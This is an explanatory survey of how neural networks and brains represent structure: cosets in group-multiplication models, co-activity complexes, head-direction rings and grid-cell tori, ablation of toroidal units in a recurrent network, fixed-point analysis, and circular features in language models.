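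Cosets and irreducible representations again describe the same object. The vertices are cosets, and the rotations of the three-dimensional space around them form an irreducible representation of A5. The analysis examines a subspace of the hidden state instead of a neuron cluster, and averaging hides any differences between the three members of a coset. Still, this is a measured shape supported by causal evidence, which the work on S5 does not offer.

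The architecture affected which cosets appeared. In Zhang and Li's survey of standard transformers, every coset pattern came from a normal subgroup. A transformer trained on A4, the group of 12 even rearrangements of four objects, predicted the correct coset of a four-element normal subgroup 99.96% of the time at positions 17 to 100 of the sequence. But it predicted the exact element 24.98% of the time, about what random guessing among the coset's four elements would give.

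Three recurrent networks trained on S5 went through eight stable stages in which they tracked only which coset of a subgroup contained the product. In six of these stages, the subgroup was not normal. One network progressed through subgroups of 24, 6 and 2 elements before it tracked the product exactly. Recurrent networks can track cosets of subgroups that are not normal because they update their state one element at a time. If the state is either q or hq, then after the next element x it is either qx or hqx, another pair of the same kind. Combining two cosets in parallel works in general only for normal subgroups.

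This doesn't contradict the coset tests on S5, which also use subgroups that are not normal. With only two inputs, a neuron can sort a by right cosets and b by left cosets, and doesn't need to combine the result with anything else.

### The divide-and-conquer conjecture

The dihedral paper ends its abstract with the conjecture that networks divide and conquer every group multiplication task. On this view, each cluster solves a smaller problem and the output layer combines the solutions. A talk abstract at the Fields Institute, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, makes a related claim, that seemingly conflicting circuit descriptions all implement an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The support differs in kind from one result to the next:

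| Result | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One irreducible representation per neuron, any finite group | Single neurons | Proved for two-layer squaring networks trained on the full table |
| Coset tests on S5 and S6 | Single neurons | Measured, with interventions |
| Sorting by irreducible representation on S5 | Membership of clusters | Measured |
| Cayley graphs in dihedral networks | Structure of clusters | Measured |
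| Tori in elementary p-group networks | Shape of clusters | Measured |
| Dodecahedron for A5 | Shape of a subspace | Measured, with interventions |

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof that two-layer networks learn the irreducible representations one at a time. Zhang and Li found a limit to how much can be inferred about the output from such features. They matched the scores that Marchetti and colleagues use for two parts of a combined group, but their models still learned one part accurately and kept only the parity of the other. Neither proof shows that a network will split its task into smaller ones.

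Groups like A5 are the difficult case because their only normal subgroups are {e} and the whole group, so a cluster can't reduce the task to multiplication in a smaller group. A July 2026 abstract, listed on Sihui Wei's page at Mila in Montreal, reports that networks trained on alternating groups, the family that includes A5, learn Schreier coset graphs. These are Cayley graphs whose points are cosets instead of elements. When every subgroup is normal, as in a cyclic group, they reduce to ordinary Cayley graphs.

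The wider definition fits more networks, but it also makes the conjecture easier to satisfy. The Schreier graph of the subgroup {e} is the Cayley graph of the whole group, so even a cluster that solves the entire task would count. The S5 network comes close to this, since the standard representation alone is enough to identify the answer and the sign representation only increases the correct answer's margin. If the task is divided into smaller problems, the division is among the coset tests inside one cluster. The conjecture is testable only if it sets limits on the size of each cluster's problem and the number of clusters in a network. The logarithmic count does this for cyclic and dihedral groups, which come in families of every size, but a count from a single group such as S5 can't show whether the number of clusters grows logarithmically with group size.

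## Shapes built from which neurons are active together

Neuroscientists also build shapes whose corners are neurons, rather than inputs as in a cluster's cloud or elements of a group as in a Cayley graph. An edge joins two neurons that are active at the same time, a filled triangle joins three, a solid tetrahedron joins four, and so on. *Topological Schemas of Memory Spaces* calls the result a coactivity complex.

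A co-activity complex has no distances, unlike a point cloud. It needs only a table of which neurons are active on which inputs, so doubling a neuron's activations doesn't change the complex. But the researcher has to decide how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active.

The same table also gives a complex with the inputs as corners, in which each neuron contributes the simplex of all the inputs that activate it. *The why, how, and when of representations for complex systems* (2020) calls this the Dowker dual and explains that it has the same number of holes as the original, so the Betti numbers are the same whether neurons or inputs serve as corners. Unlike a point cloud, a co-activity complex reduces each response to on or off.

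### The nerve theorem

A neuron's response range is the set of inputs, or of positions in a room, on which it is active. By the nerve theorem, the complex built from the overlaps between ranges has the same Betti numbers as the space they cover if each range, and each region that several ranges share, can shrink to a point within itself. Each must therefore be in one piece and have no holes. Convex ranges, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, always meet this condition because overlaps of convex sets are convex. *What makes a neural code convex?* (2015) uses this fact.

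Suppose four neurons cover a circle:

| Neuron | Response range | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300° to 60°, through 0° | B and D |
| B | 30° to 150° | A and C |
| C | 120° to 240° | B and D |
| D | 210° to 330° | C and A |

The complex has four corners and four edges but no triangles, because no three neurons are ever active together. It is a four-sided loop with the same Betti numbers as the circle, (1, 1, 0). The loop can't be detected from any single neuron, because each neuron's range is an arc that would look the same on a straight line.

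The method fails if one neuron responds in two separate places. Suppose a single neuron replaces A and C, responding around both 0° and 180°. It overlaps B and D, which do not overlap each other, so the complex is a path of two edges with no loop. The method can also produce a loop where none exists. Suppose four neurons have ranges that overlap in order along a corridor, which has no loop. If the first neuron also responds at the far end, where it overlaps the fourth, the complex is a four-sided loop.

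Overlaps can break the condition even when every range is in one piece. In *What can topology tell us about the neural code?*, Curto (2016) draws a ring covered by three ranges, two of which overlap in two separate places. The complex of these ranges has no loop, although the ring does.

### What the complex would show for modular addition

The same problem arises for the simple neurons of modular addition. Suppose the neurons have no bias and count as active when their preactivation is above zero. Each neuron in a torus cluster is then active on half the torus, in one piece without holes, but the active regions of two neurons usually overlap in two separate pieces. For example, suppose one neuron peaks where inputs a and b are both at 0°, and another peaks where a is at 90° and b is at 0°. With b at 0°, both neurons are active at a = 45° and at a = 225°, but no path through the overlap connects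 these two points, so the theorem does not apply. Counting a neuron as active only above half its maximum preactivation fixes this, because all the overlaps become convex. The cluster then needs enough neurons for the smaller regions to cover the torus.

In a disc cluster, each neuron is active on half of the disc, and the boundary of each half passes through the centre. These halves cover everything except the centre, so the co-activity complex has a loop even though the point cloud is a disc. The complex depends only on the direction of the vector sum, not its length. A small positive bias removes the loop. With n = 59 and waves of height 1, a bias above 0.053 makes the inputs nearest the centre activate every neuron, which fills in the complex. A co-activity complex can therefore detect a hole too small for persistent homology to find in the point cloud, but it can't show how large the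 hole is.

### Recovering a room from co-firing

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, asked what someone could learn about a room from the firing of these cells without knowing where their place fields were.

Curto and Itskov simulated an animal wandering for 50 minutes through each of five square environments, which had between zero and four holes that it could not enter. Seventy simulated place cells covered each environment, with circular fields whose radii were 10% to 15% of the side length. They divided the firing into 250-millisecond windows and counted a cell as active in a window if it fired at six or more times its average rate. Each set of cells active in the same window became a simplex.

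They ran 300 trials per environment and counted a trial as correct only if the first five Betti numbers all matched. With little noise, nearly every trial was correct. When they moved 10% of each cell's spikes to random times, more than half were still correct. When they mixed cells from different environments, every trial produced holes of higher dimension, which a flat room can't have. The method can therefore show when a set of neurons does not represent a flat space.

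These results hold only if the animal explores the whole environment, its place fields cover that environment, and each hole is wider than a place field.

Real place cells also sometimes violate the nerve theorem's condition, because 5% to 10% of them have two separate fields in an environment about a metre across. Curto and Itskov detect such cells by linking any two co-firing sets that differ by one cell. If the sets containing a cell fall into two unconnected parts, they replace that cell with two, one for each part. With this step, the method still performed very well when 10% of the cells had two fields. The step works only where other cells also cover each field, because those cells distinguish one place from the other.

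A polysemantic neuron in an artificial network, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, poses the same problem. The same step might split it into two corners if enough other neurons respond to only one of the two features.

Curto and Itskov also used links between co-firing sets to estimate distances between positions. With 90 simulated cells, the estimates were off by an average of 3.6% of the room's side length, less than a third of a typical field's radius. Co-firing therefore carries information about geometry as well as topology, though the simulations do not show that the brain uses it.

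### Clique topology in rat recordings

In *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) analyzed real recordings using only the correlation between each pair of neurons. They joined pairs with edges one at a time, in decreasing order of correlation. After adding each edge, they filled in every clique (a set of neurons in which every pair is joined) and counted the remaining holes.

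The procedure depends only on the order of the correlations, which is useful because the correlation between two place cells falls nonlinearly as their fields get further apart. However, three neurons form a filled triangle whenever all three pairs are correlated, even if the three never fire together. For example, if three neurons' ranges cover a circle and overlap only in pairs, a co-activity complex has a loop, but the clique rule fills it in.

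Giusti and colleagues asked whether the correlations behave like distances between points in some space, rather than trying to identify a particular shape. In such a space, if one point is close to two others, those two can't be far apart, so cliques form easily and there are few holes. For each recording, they summed the holes over the whole sequence of edges and compared the total with totals from randomly shuffled correlations and from random points in cubes of various dimensions.

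They had 18 recordings from five rats, each with 60 to 88 neurons:

| Activity | Recordings | Consistent with distances |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring an open box | 9 | 8 |
| Running in a wheel | 5 | 5 |
| REM sleep | 4 | 3 |

In the exploration recording analysed most closely, the hole counts were about a tenth of those for shuffled correlations. Simulated cells with the rats' measured place fields reproduced this pattern. Simulated cells with scrambled fields matched the pattern in their count of loops, but not in their counts of two- and three-dimensional holes.

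Giusti and colleagues had not expected to find the pattern during wheel running and sleep, when the animal is not moving through space. They concluded that the hippocampal circuit itself shapes the correlations. But their test is permissive. It allows points in as many dimensions as there are neurons, and rejects a recording only if it has too many holes. Passing the test shows that correlations behave like distances, but it doesn't show that they reflect locations on the floor of a box. The sleep recordings also lasted only 30 seconds to four minutes.

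### Adding direction

Co-firing doesn't show whether one neuron influences another, and one way to add direction is to use the wiring between them. Reimann, Nolte and colleagues (2017), in *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link*, found far more high-dimensional directed cliques in reconstructed rat-like cortical circuitry than in comparable random networks. The more of these cliques two neurons shared, the more correlated their firing was.

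Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, builds directed complexes of small artificial networks from the effects of suppressing neurons. The corners are the hidden neurons. A directed simplex is an ordered list in which the last neuron is the target and the others are the predictors. The construction tests each candidate in four steps:

1. Take 128 inputs that the network assigns to the same class.
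2. Move each input so that the activations of all the predictors fall at equal rates to zero, changing the input as little as possible.
3. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether the target's typical change exceeds a small margin, normally 1% of its standard deviation over the inputs.
4. Add the simplex if the p-value is below a cutoff and the complex already contains all its faces, the shorter lists left after removing one neuron.

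Moving the input avoids patterns of activity that no real input could produce, which can occur when a researcher sets a neuron to zero. It also allows suppressing a neuron to affect neurons in its own layer or an earlier one. Each simplex gets a value between 0 and 1, the fraction of the predictors' activity that must disappear before the effect becomes and stays significant. A simplex can't have a lower value than any of its faces.

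### Handcrafted and trained networks

Bleher's networks classify points (x, y) in the plane by quadrant. One architecture has two hidden layers of four neurons each, and the other has hidden layers of three and four neurons. Bleher set the weights of one network of each kind by hand so that its computation was known. Each first-layer neuron detects the sign of one coordinate in the eight-neuron network, but mixes both coordinates in the seven-neuron network.

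For the upper right quadrant of the eight-neuron network, one first-layer neuron has the activation x, another has y, and a second-layer neuron has x + y. Suppressing the x neuron moves the points left, which lowers x + y and gives an edge from the x neuron to the sum neuron. The y neuron has an edge to the sum neuron for the same reason. Suppressing the sum neuron moves the points diagonally towards the origin, which lowers both x and y and gives edges back to the first layer, although no weights run in that direction. These four edges have the lowest values in the complex, so the complex correctly identifies the neurons that compute the class.

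The construction misses the most important joint relation among these neurons. A point is in the upper right quadrant only if x and y are both positive, and a triangle from the x and y neurons to the sum neuron would naturally show this. But suppressing the x neuron leaves the y neuron unchanged, so the construction puts no edge between them and never tests the triangle.

The triangles that do appear are less informative. One has the x neuron and the sum neuron as predictors and the upper left quadrant's neuron as its target. Suppressing both predictors moves the points along the same path as suppressing the x neuron alone, so the triangle adds little information beyond the edge from the x neuron. Bleher acknowledges that the test never compares the joint effect of predictors with their individual effects, so it is unclear whether the larger simplices show real interactions.

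The trained networks, which classify at least 99.7% of points correctly, have much larger complexes. The table gives the number of simplices, including the neurons themselves, with three random seeds for the untrained networks:

| Hidden neurons | Quadrant | Handcrafted | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Upper right | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 8 | Upper left | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
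| 8 | Lower left | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 8 | Lower right | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |
| 7 | Upper right | 13 | 365 | 15, 10, 11 |
| 7 | Upper left | 17 | 346 | 327, 10, 11 |
| 7 | Lower left | 13 | 87 | 30, 10, 7 |
| 7 | Lower right | 23 | 32 | 19, 23, 19 |

Simplices have at most three neurons in the handcrafted networks and up to five in the trained ones. But some untrained networks match the trained ones in both size and dimension, so neither is evidence of learning. The counts also overstate the amount of structure, because each ordering of the same predictors can count separately. One test with four predictors can add 24 simplices, so the 120 five-neuron simplices in the largest trained complex could come from only five tests.

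### Dependence on the statistical correction

Testing many candidates produces some false positives, so Bleher uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level of 0.01 by the number of candidates of the same dimension. Seven neurons have 42 possible edges, so the cutoff for an edge is about 0.00024.

The correction changes the complexes for five of the eight trained input sets but none of the handcrafted complexes. The largest change is in the seven-neuron network's lower left quadrant, where the complex goes from 24 edges and 196 larger simplices to 18 edges and 62 larger simplices. The whole difference comes from removing six edges with p-values between 0.0009 and 0.0054. A simplex needs all its faces, so losing one edge also rules out every larger simplex that contains it. Across all the trained complexes, the correction rejected 21 candidates, which kept another 206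 from being tested.

The larger simplices, which an ordinary network diagram can't show, are thus the least reliable part of a trained complex. The edges have better support. Bleher compared the handcrafted complexes with four existing methods for finding the connections that matter to a network's output. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the existing method kept every edge that both approaches could represent. Only a third to a half of the complexes' edges could be compared this way, since the existing methods can't represent links within a layer or back to an earlier one.

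### What the complexes add, and at what scale

The complexes describe how neurons change together on a particular kind of input, which a list of single-neuron responses leaves out. Bleher used the complexes to identify mixtures of classes. For inputs near the border between two quadrants, the complex should be closer to the complexes of those two quadrants than to those of the other two. This held for all four borders in each handcrafted network and for three of the four in each trained network.

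The complexes did not identify polysemantic neurons. Bleher had expected such neurons to belong to many simplices, but in the handcrafted seven-neuron network, the neuron for the lower right quadrant belonged to 14 maximal simplices (those not contained in a larger one), while the six neurons that mix both coordinates belonged to two to seven each. Bleher also reports no Betti numbers for the directed complexes, so these complexes do not yet describe the shape of a learned representation in the way that a torus or a disc does.

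Bleher tested the method only on these networks of seven or eight hidden neurons, and names larger networks and natural data as the next steps. The main obstacle to using it on larger networks is the number of possible edges and triangles. A layer of 512 neurons, as in some modular-addition networks, has 261,632 possible directed edges and about 133 million possible directed triangles. One remedy Bleher suggests is to let each corner stand for several neurons. In modular addition, a corner could stand for a whole frequency cluster, which would reduce the layer to a handful of corners.

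## Rings and tori in brain recordings and recurrent networks

Neuroscientists apply the same steps to recordings from animals. They select a population of neurons, treat the firing rates at each moment as one point, and look for the shape of the resulting cloud. Recordings are harder to work with than a modular-addition network because the cloud contains only the states that occurred during the session, firing is noisy, and the electrodes reach only a small part of the population. But recordings also let researchers check whether the shape persists without input, for example during sleep.

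### The ring of head-direction cells

Head-direction cells fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction. If a population of them encodes only head direction, its states should form a ring. Neuroscientists tested this in the anterodorsal thalamus of mice foraging in an open space. They used every thalamic cell they had recorded, only 10, 22 and 37 in three of the animals, and counted spikes in windows of about 100 milliseconds. Using persistent homology, they found one long-lived loop and no sign of a torus.

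They then fitted a closed curve to the cloud and gave each state the coordinate of the nearest point on the curve. The calculation never used the measured head angle, but the coordinate closely followed it, apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction. In one mouse, the coordinate accounted for about 94% of the neurons' shared variation and the measured angle for about 75%. The difference may arise because the cells track the animal's own estimate of its direction, which can differ from the true one, though errors in measuring the head angle could also contribute.

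PCA often failed to reveal the ring because it takes waves of several frequencies to describe a neuron that fires over a narrow range of directions. This problem doesn't arise for a cluster of simple neurons because the cluster has only one frequency.

During REM sleep, the states formed essentially the same ring, and the activity drifted around it at random. In non-REM sleep, the long-lived loop disappeared because the overall firing rate rose and fell, and the ring shrank towards a point as the rate dropped. The states therefore formed a cone, which has no hole. The angle could still be read except near the tip, just as it can be read from the Pizza disc except near the centre. In both cases, the states encode the angle even though they don't form a loop.

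The ring also appears in the postsubiculum, a cortical area. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) reads a virtual head direction from the ring and uses it to recover the tuning of a second cell type, the fast-spiking cells, during waking.

### Why grid cells should form a torus

Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation that differ only in phase, much as neurons in a frequency cluster share a frequency and differ in phase.

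*Hexagons all the way down* (2025) models an idealised grid cell as the sum of three plane waves. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles of two of the waves at the animal's position. Because the three waves have equal wavelengths and directions 60° apart, the third angle can be written as θ₁ + θ₂, and the cell's response is

cos(θ₁ + φ₁) + cos(θ₂ + φ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + φ₁ + φ₂).

The first two terms have the form of a simple neuron, with θ₁ and θ₂ in place of u and v. The third has the form of the extra wave in a + b found in some Attention 1.0 neurons. Each wave contributes two coordinates, by the same expansion as for simple neurons, so a module's cloud fits in six dimensions. Two independent angles determine all six coordinates, so the cloud is a torus, as in MLP-Concat.

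The floor of a room is not shaped like a torus. As the animal walks in a straight line, the state of a grid-cell module circles the torus repeatedly, and one module alone can't distinguish places that are a whole number of lattice steps apart.

### Finding the torus in rats

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats. They had to find the modules first, and the method they devised ignores phase:

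1. Divide the open arena into 10-centimetre squares and map each cell's firing rate.
2. Correlate the map with shifted copies of itself, keeping shifts of 30 to 100 centimetres. Two cells whose lattices differ only in phase give nearly the same result.
3. Place the cells in a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that puts similar items close together.
4. Group them with DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones.

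The largest group in each recording consisted mainly of cells without a periodic pattern. The other groups were grid modules, six in all. In one recording, two groups had similar spacing and orientation, so Gardner and colleagues merged them. They also set aside cells that were strongly tuned to head direction, which left between 65 and 149 cells per module in the first open-arena analysis.

Finding the shape in brain recordings took more preparation than finding it in an artificial network. Gardner and colleagues smoothed the spikes over time, sampled the firing rates every 50 milliseconds and kept the 15,000 most active moments. They projected these onto six principal components and selected 1,200 representative points. They measured distance by how strongly points belonged to each other's neighbourhoods, then computed the barcode with Ripser.

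In the open arena, all six modules had the barcode of a torus. Each of the four long bars in these barcodes was longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, made by shifting each cell's spike train by a separate random amount. Because holes were counted modulo 47, the barcodes also rule out a Klein bottle.

The shuffles remove all coordination between cells, so a stronger result in the real data shows that the cells act together. It does not test whether they form a torus rather than some other shape. Gardner and colleagues call the test heuristic. Their choice of six components also calls for caution, because they justified it partly by how clearly the two loops stood out, though the three-wave model gives an independent reason for choosing six.

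Circular coordinates are better evidence. Gardner and colleagues used the two loops to assign each moment a position on the torus. The vast majority of cells fired around a single spot on it, although each fired at many places in the arena. The researchers also compared how well position on the torus and position in the room predicted a cell's firing. To make the comparison fair, they took the torus coordinates from a different environment and left out the cell under test. Position on the torus predicted firing better in five of the six modules.

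### The torus without the room

The other environment was a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the cells' regular lattices. The torus remained, and the cells' preferred spots on it moved by an average of only 31.5 degrees between the two environments, compared with 135.8 degrees after shuffling.

In sleep, the torus appeared in five of six modules during REM and four of six during slow-wave sleep. Gardner and colleagues suggest that one module, S1, didn't show it in either because it had only 72 cells. Cell count can't be the whole reason, since another module showed the torus in both kinds of sleep with 65. The mixture of cells probably matters too. In module R1, all 111 cells together showed no torus in slow-wave sleep, but the 69 that fired in bursts did. R1 and S1 also had the most cells of a type whose firing is tied to the brain's theta rhythm and often to head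 direction. A cluster can therefore contain neurons that meet its sorting rule but obscure its shape.

The torus persists in sleep, which is evidence about how it arises. A feedforward circuit could produce a torus by combining inputs that carry the animal's position, but the correlations among those inputs change in sleep. In a continuous attractor network, connections among the cells restrict their activity to a continuous set of states. Gardner and colleagues argue that only a continuous attractor model predicts an unchanged torus, though they don't exclude a feedforward contribution.

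*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. The recordings used both electrodes and calcium imaging, an optical method. The mice moved in only one dimension, so the second dimension of the torus can't simply reflect their path.

However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, used real data and a simple model to show that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on it. The lattice pattern alone may therefore not explain a toroidal barcode, so a missing torus could reflect a change in rhythm rather than in what the cells encode.

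None of these recordings shows that the animal needs the torus. Grid cells are thought to support path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025) reports that researchers could decode accumulated self-motion from mouse grid cells, but leaves open whether the adding up happens in the grid-cell network or upstream of it. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (2024) also describes path integration as likely to involve more than the grid cells.

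### Removing the torus from a trained network

In an artificial network, a researcher can silence any set of units and measure the effect. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, did this with a recurrent network that performs path integration. The model, which they adapted from Sorscher and colleagues, has 4,096 recurrent units and updates its state g at each step from the previous state and the current velocity v:

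g_t = ReLU(W_g g_{t−1} + W_v v_t).

The network receives the starting position as the activity of 512 simulated place cells and has to predict their activity along a 20-step path. Schøyen and colleagues trained it in three environments of the same size and shape, with the place cells' centres at different random positions in each.

Schøyen and colleagues sorted the units into 18 clusters by their firing patterns. Three clusters, with 604 units in total, jointly formed a torus, and the same units did so in all three environments. Most of these units resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes, and few looked like grid cells. For comparison, the researchers took the 604 units with the highest grid scores, a measure of how hexagonal a unit's firing pattern is. The two sets shared 56 units, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

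Band cells can form a torus, as grid cells do. The activity of an ideal band cell follows one plane wave, while that of an ideal grid cell is the sum of three. If three sets of stripes have equal spacing and lie 60° apart, the band cells' activity spans the same six dimensions as a grid module's, and a linear map turns one into the other. The two populations then have the same shape, even though no neuron in one resembles a neuron in the other.

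To remove a unit, Schøyen and colleagues set all its incoming weights to zero, which silences it completely because the units have no bias. They removed units ten at a time, in random order, from the toroidal set or the high-grid set, and removed units from the whole network as a control. After each removal, they measured the error in the decoded position at the twentieth step. They ran each experiment 30 times, with an intact trained network and an untrained one as the best and worst cases.

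Removing high-grid units raised the error about as much as removing random ones, while removing toroidal units raised it much faster. Removing 50 toroidal units left the torus in place but made one of its holes less persistent. Removing 200 broke down the torus, and the network could barely track position. Removing 200 random units left the torus intact.

These results are numerically consistent. Removing 200 toroidal units takes away a third of the toroidal set. Removing 200 random units takes away only about 29 toroidal units, and removing 200 from the high-grid set takes away about 19, which is at most 5% of the toroidal set in either case.

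The experiment is good evidence that the network depends on these units, but weaker evidence that it depends on the torus itself, because silencing the units destroys both the torus and anything else they contribute. Silencing strongly active units also disturbs the rest of the network more, so a stricter control would silence sets of units with matched activity. A more direct test would move the state to another point on the torus and check that the decoded position moves with it, as Zhang and Li did when they swapped states within the dodecahedron.

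Like the toroidal units, two smaller clusters of units that fired near the walls had a significant effect on the error. Schøyen and colleagues left these clusters for later study because they contained so few units.

### Whether the task produces grid cells

Several research groups had reported that grid-like units emerge when a network learns path integration, which suggested that the task explains why brains have grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the training method and how the network had to report its position. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Few had grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit had a grid score above their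 threshold.

Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the output they were trained to produce. Networks that had to report coordinates, or the activity of place cells with simple bell-shaped fields, did not develop them. Grid-like units appeared only when the target place cells had a ring of inhibition around the field, known as a Mexican hat profile. This profile favours one wavelength, so the target already contains a preferred spacing.

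Even the exact formula mattered. The earlier papers described the profile as a difference of two Gaussians, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which normalises each curve across all the place cells. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched the region where theory predicted Gaussian differences would work, one run in 1,086 had better grid scores than the softmax version. Two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not. The width of the place fields also set the spacing of the grid, and almost every network developed only one spacing, whereas the brain has several modules with different spacings.

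Schøyen and colleagues accept most of this. They write that such patterns exist for only a small part of the possible settings, that their torus is probably just as sensitive, and that their network has only one module. They defend the model by saying that Sorscher and colleagues stated its assumptions clearly, and that they themselves chose the same settings to study the patterns already found there.

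Despite the objection, the removal experiment still shows what one trained network relies on, though not what path integration requires. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) provides another counterexample, a recurrent network that tracks position without grid cells. It also lists extra constraints under which other models form grid cells. One is conformal isometry, which requires equal steps in the room to cause equal changes in the population's activity, whatever the direction.

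Schaeffer and colleagues' count does not show how often path integration produces a torus, because a grid score describes a single unit. A network could have a torus made up of band cells and still fail their test completely. Researchers would have to measure the shape of the population's activity in networks like these to find out. Some may well represent position on a flat sheet instead, since the arena does not wrap around.

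### Fixed points

A recurrent network also has a structure that a feedforward network lacks, the way its state changes over time. Its update rule can be written h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h is the state and x the input. A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant:

h* = F(h*, x*).

A network with one unit and no input can follow the rule h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The network's fixed points are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. From a starting value of 0.1, the state moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and then settles at 0.96. From −0.1 it settles at −0.96. The fixed point at 0 is unstable because small deviations from it grow. Small deviations from the other two die away, so both are stable and the unit can remember one bit.

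In larger networks, researchers find the fixed points numerically and approximate the update around each one by a linear rule:

h_t ≈ h* + J(h_{t−1} − h*).

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each unit's next value changes with each unit's current value. Its eigenvalues give the factors by which deviations in particular directions grow or shrink at each step. A deviation dies away if its factor is smaller than 1 in size and stays if its factor is exactly 1. In a continuous attractor, the fixed points form an unbroken line, ring or torus, and deviations along that shape have a factor of 1, so the network can hold any value on it.

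### Comparing thousands of recurrent networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues used fixed points to study what differently built networks have in common. They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 random seeds for each combination, this gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

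They compared the networks' geometry with SVCCA, which keeps each network's leading principal components and then looks for linear maps that make two networks' responses to the same inputs correlate as highly as possible. On all three tasks, the results grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function. The arrangement of fixed points varied far less:

| Task | Fixed points | Differences between kinds of network |
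|---|---|---|
| Remember three bits | Eight stable points, with unstable points between them | Very small |
| Produce a sine wave of a requested frequency | One for each frequency, with the state circling around it | Not systematic |
| Add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other | An approximate line | By activation function, but not strongly by architecture |

In the three-bit task, for example, three independent copies of the one-unit memory would have 3³ = 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and sit at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of bits. Another 12 lie on the edges and are unstable in one direction, 6 lie on the faces and are unstable in two, and the one at the centre is unstable in all three.

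The trained networks had these same kinds of fixed point, and their activity roughly traced out a cube. Maheswaranathan and colleagues represented each network's fixed points as a graph and compared the graphs. An arrow from one fixed point to another represented the probability that a state starting near the first would end at the second.

Part of the agreement follows from the task, because any network that holds eight combinations of bits indefinitely needs eight separate stable states or sets of states. The unstable points and the routes between them are more informative because they show how the network switches from one memory to another.

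The comparison also left out the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, because the method can't match graphs of different sizes. These networks are the most likely to have a different arrangement, so the reported agreement is somewhat too high.

On the adding task, the networks used the same strategy but implemented it differently. The simplest architecture stored the running total along one direction, with an eigenvalue of 1. Architectures with learned gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, spread the total over several directions with eigenvalues near 1.

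### Which level to compare

Maheswaranathan and colleagues included untrained networks as a control. Measured by SVCCA, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more alike than either was to the tanh networks. Two networks can therefore score high because they are built alike, or score low even if they solve the task the same way. CKA, the score applied to the Clock and the Pizza, gave similar groupings by architecture and activation function. The modular-addition networks all use ReLU, so differences in activation function can't distort their scores, but an untrained baseline would still make those scores easier to interpret.

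Across these experiments, single units vary most. Grid cells and band cells can both form a torus, and small changes to the required output determine whether grid cells appear at all. Geometry varies less but still depends on the architecture. Coarser descriptions, such as the number of holes or the arrangement of fixed points, vary least, partly because they keep less information. A match at this level is therefore evidence of a shared solution only if the networks could have solved the task with a different arrangement.

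Agreement at the coarse level is also limited. In Zhang and Li (2026), a network's architecture affected which cosets it tracked. This result and the 2025 network that tracks position without grid cells suggest that a task narrows the range of solutions but doesn't determine a single one. They also give no reason to expect a ring or torus found in one network to be present in the next, so researchers have to measure the shape again for each comparison and test whether the network uses it.

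## Curved representations in language models

Measuring a shape and testing whether the network uses it are both harder in a language model. Most neurons take part in many representations at once, researchers know of no set of waves for sorting them, and they can't record the model's response to every possible text.

Researchers who study language models tend to examine subspaces spanned by a few directions in activation space, instead of clusters of neurons. They usually look in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each token and to which every layer adds its output. They test the model on a sample of prompts instead of every possible input.

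One way to find a subspace is to train a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary, while a penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and its weight on an input is the feature's activity.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for representations that need more than one dimension. They reasoned that if a model stores the days of the week around a circle, a sparse autoencoder will learn many features that point to different places on it, because its sparsity penalty discourages using two features at once. If there are seven evenly spaced features, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and all other pairs have negative similarity.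 The researchers linked features whose similarity exceeded a cutoff and treated each connected set as a cluster. Links between neighbours can therefore join all seven day features into one cluster, even though two thirds of the pairs would fail the cutoff.

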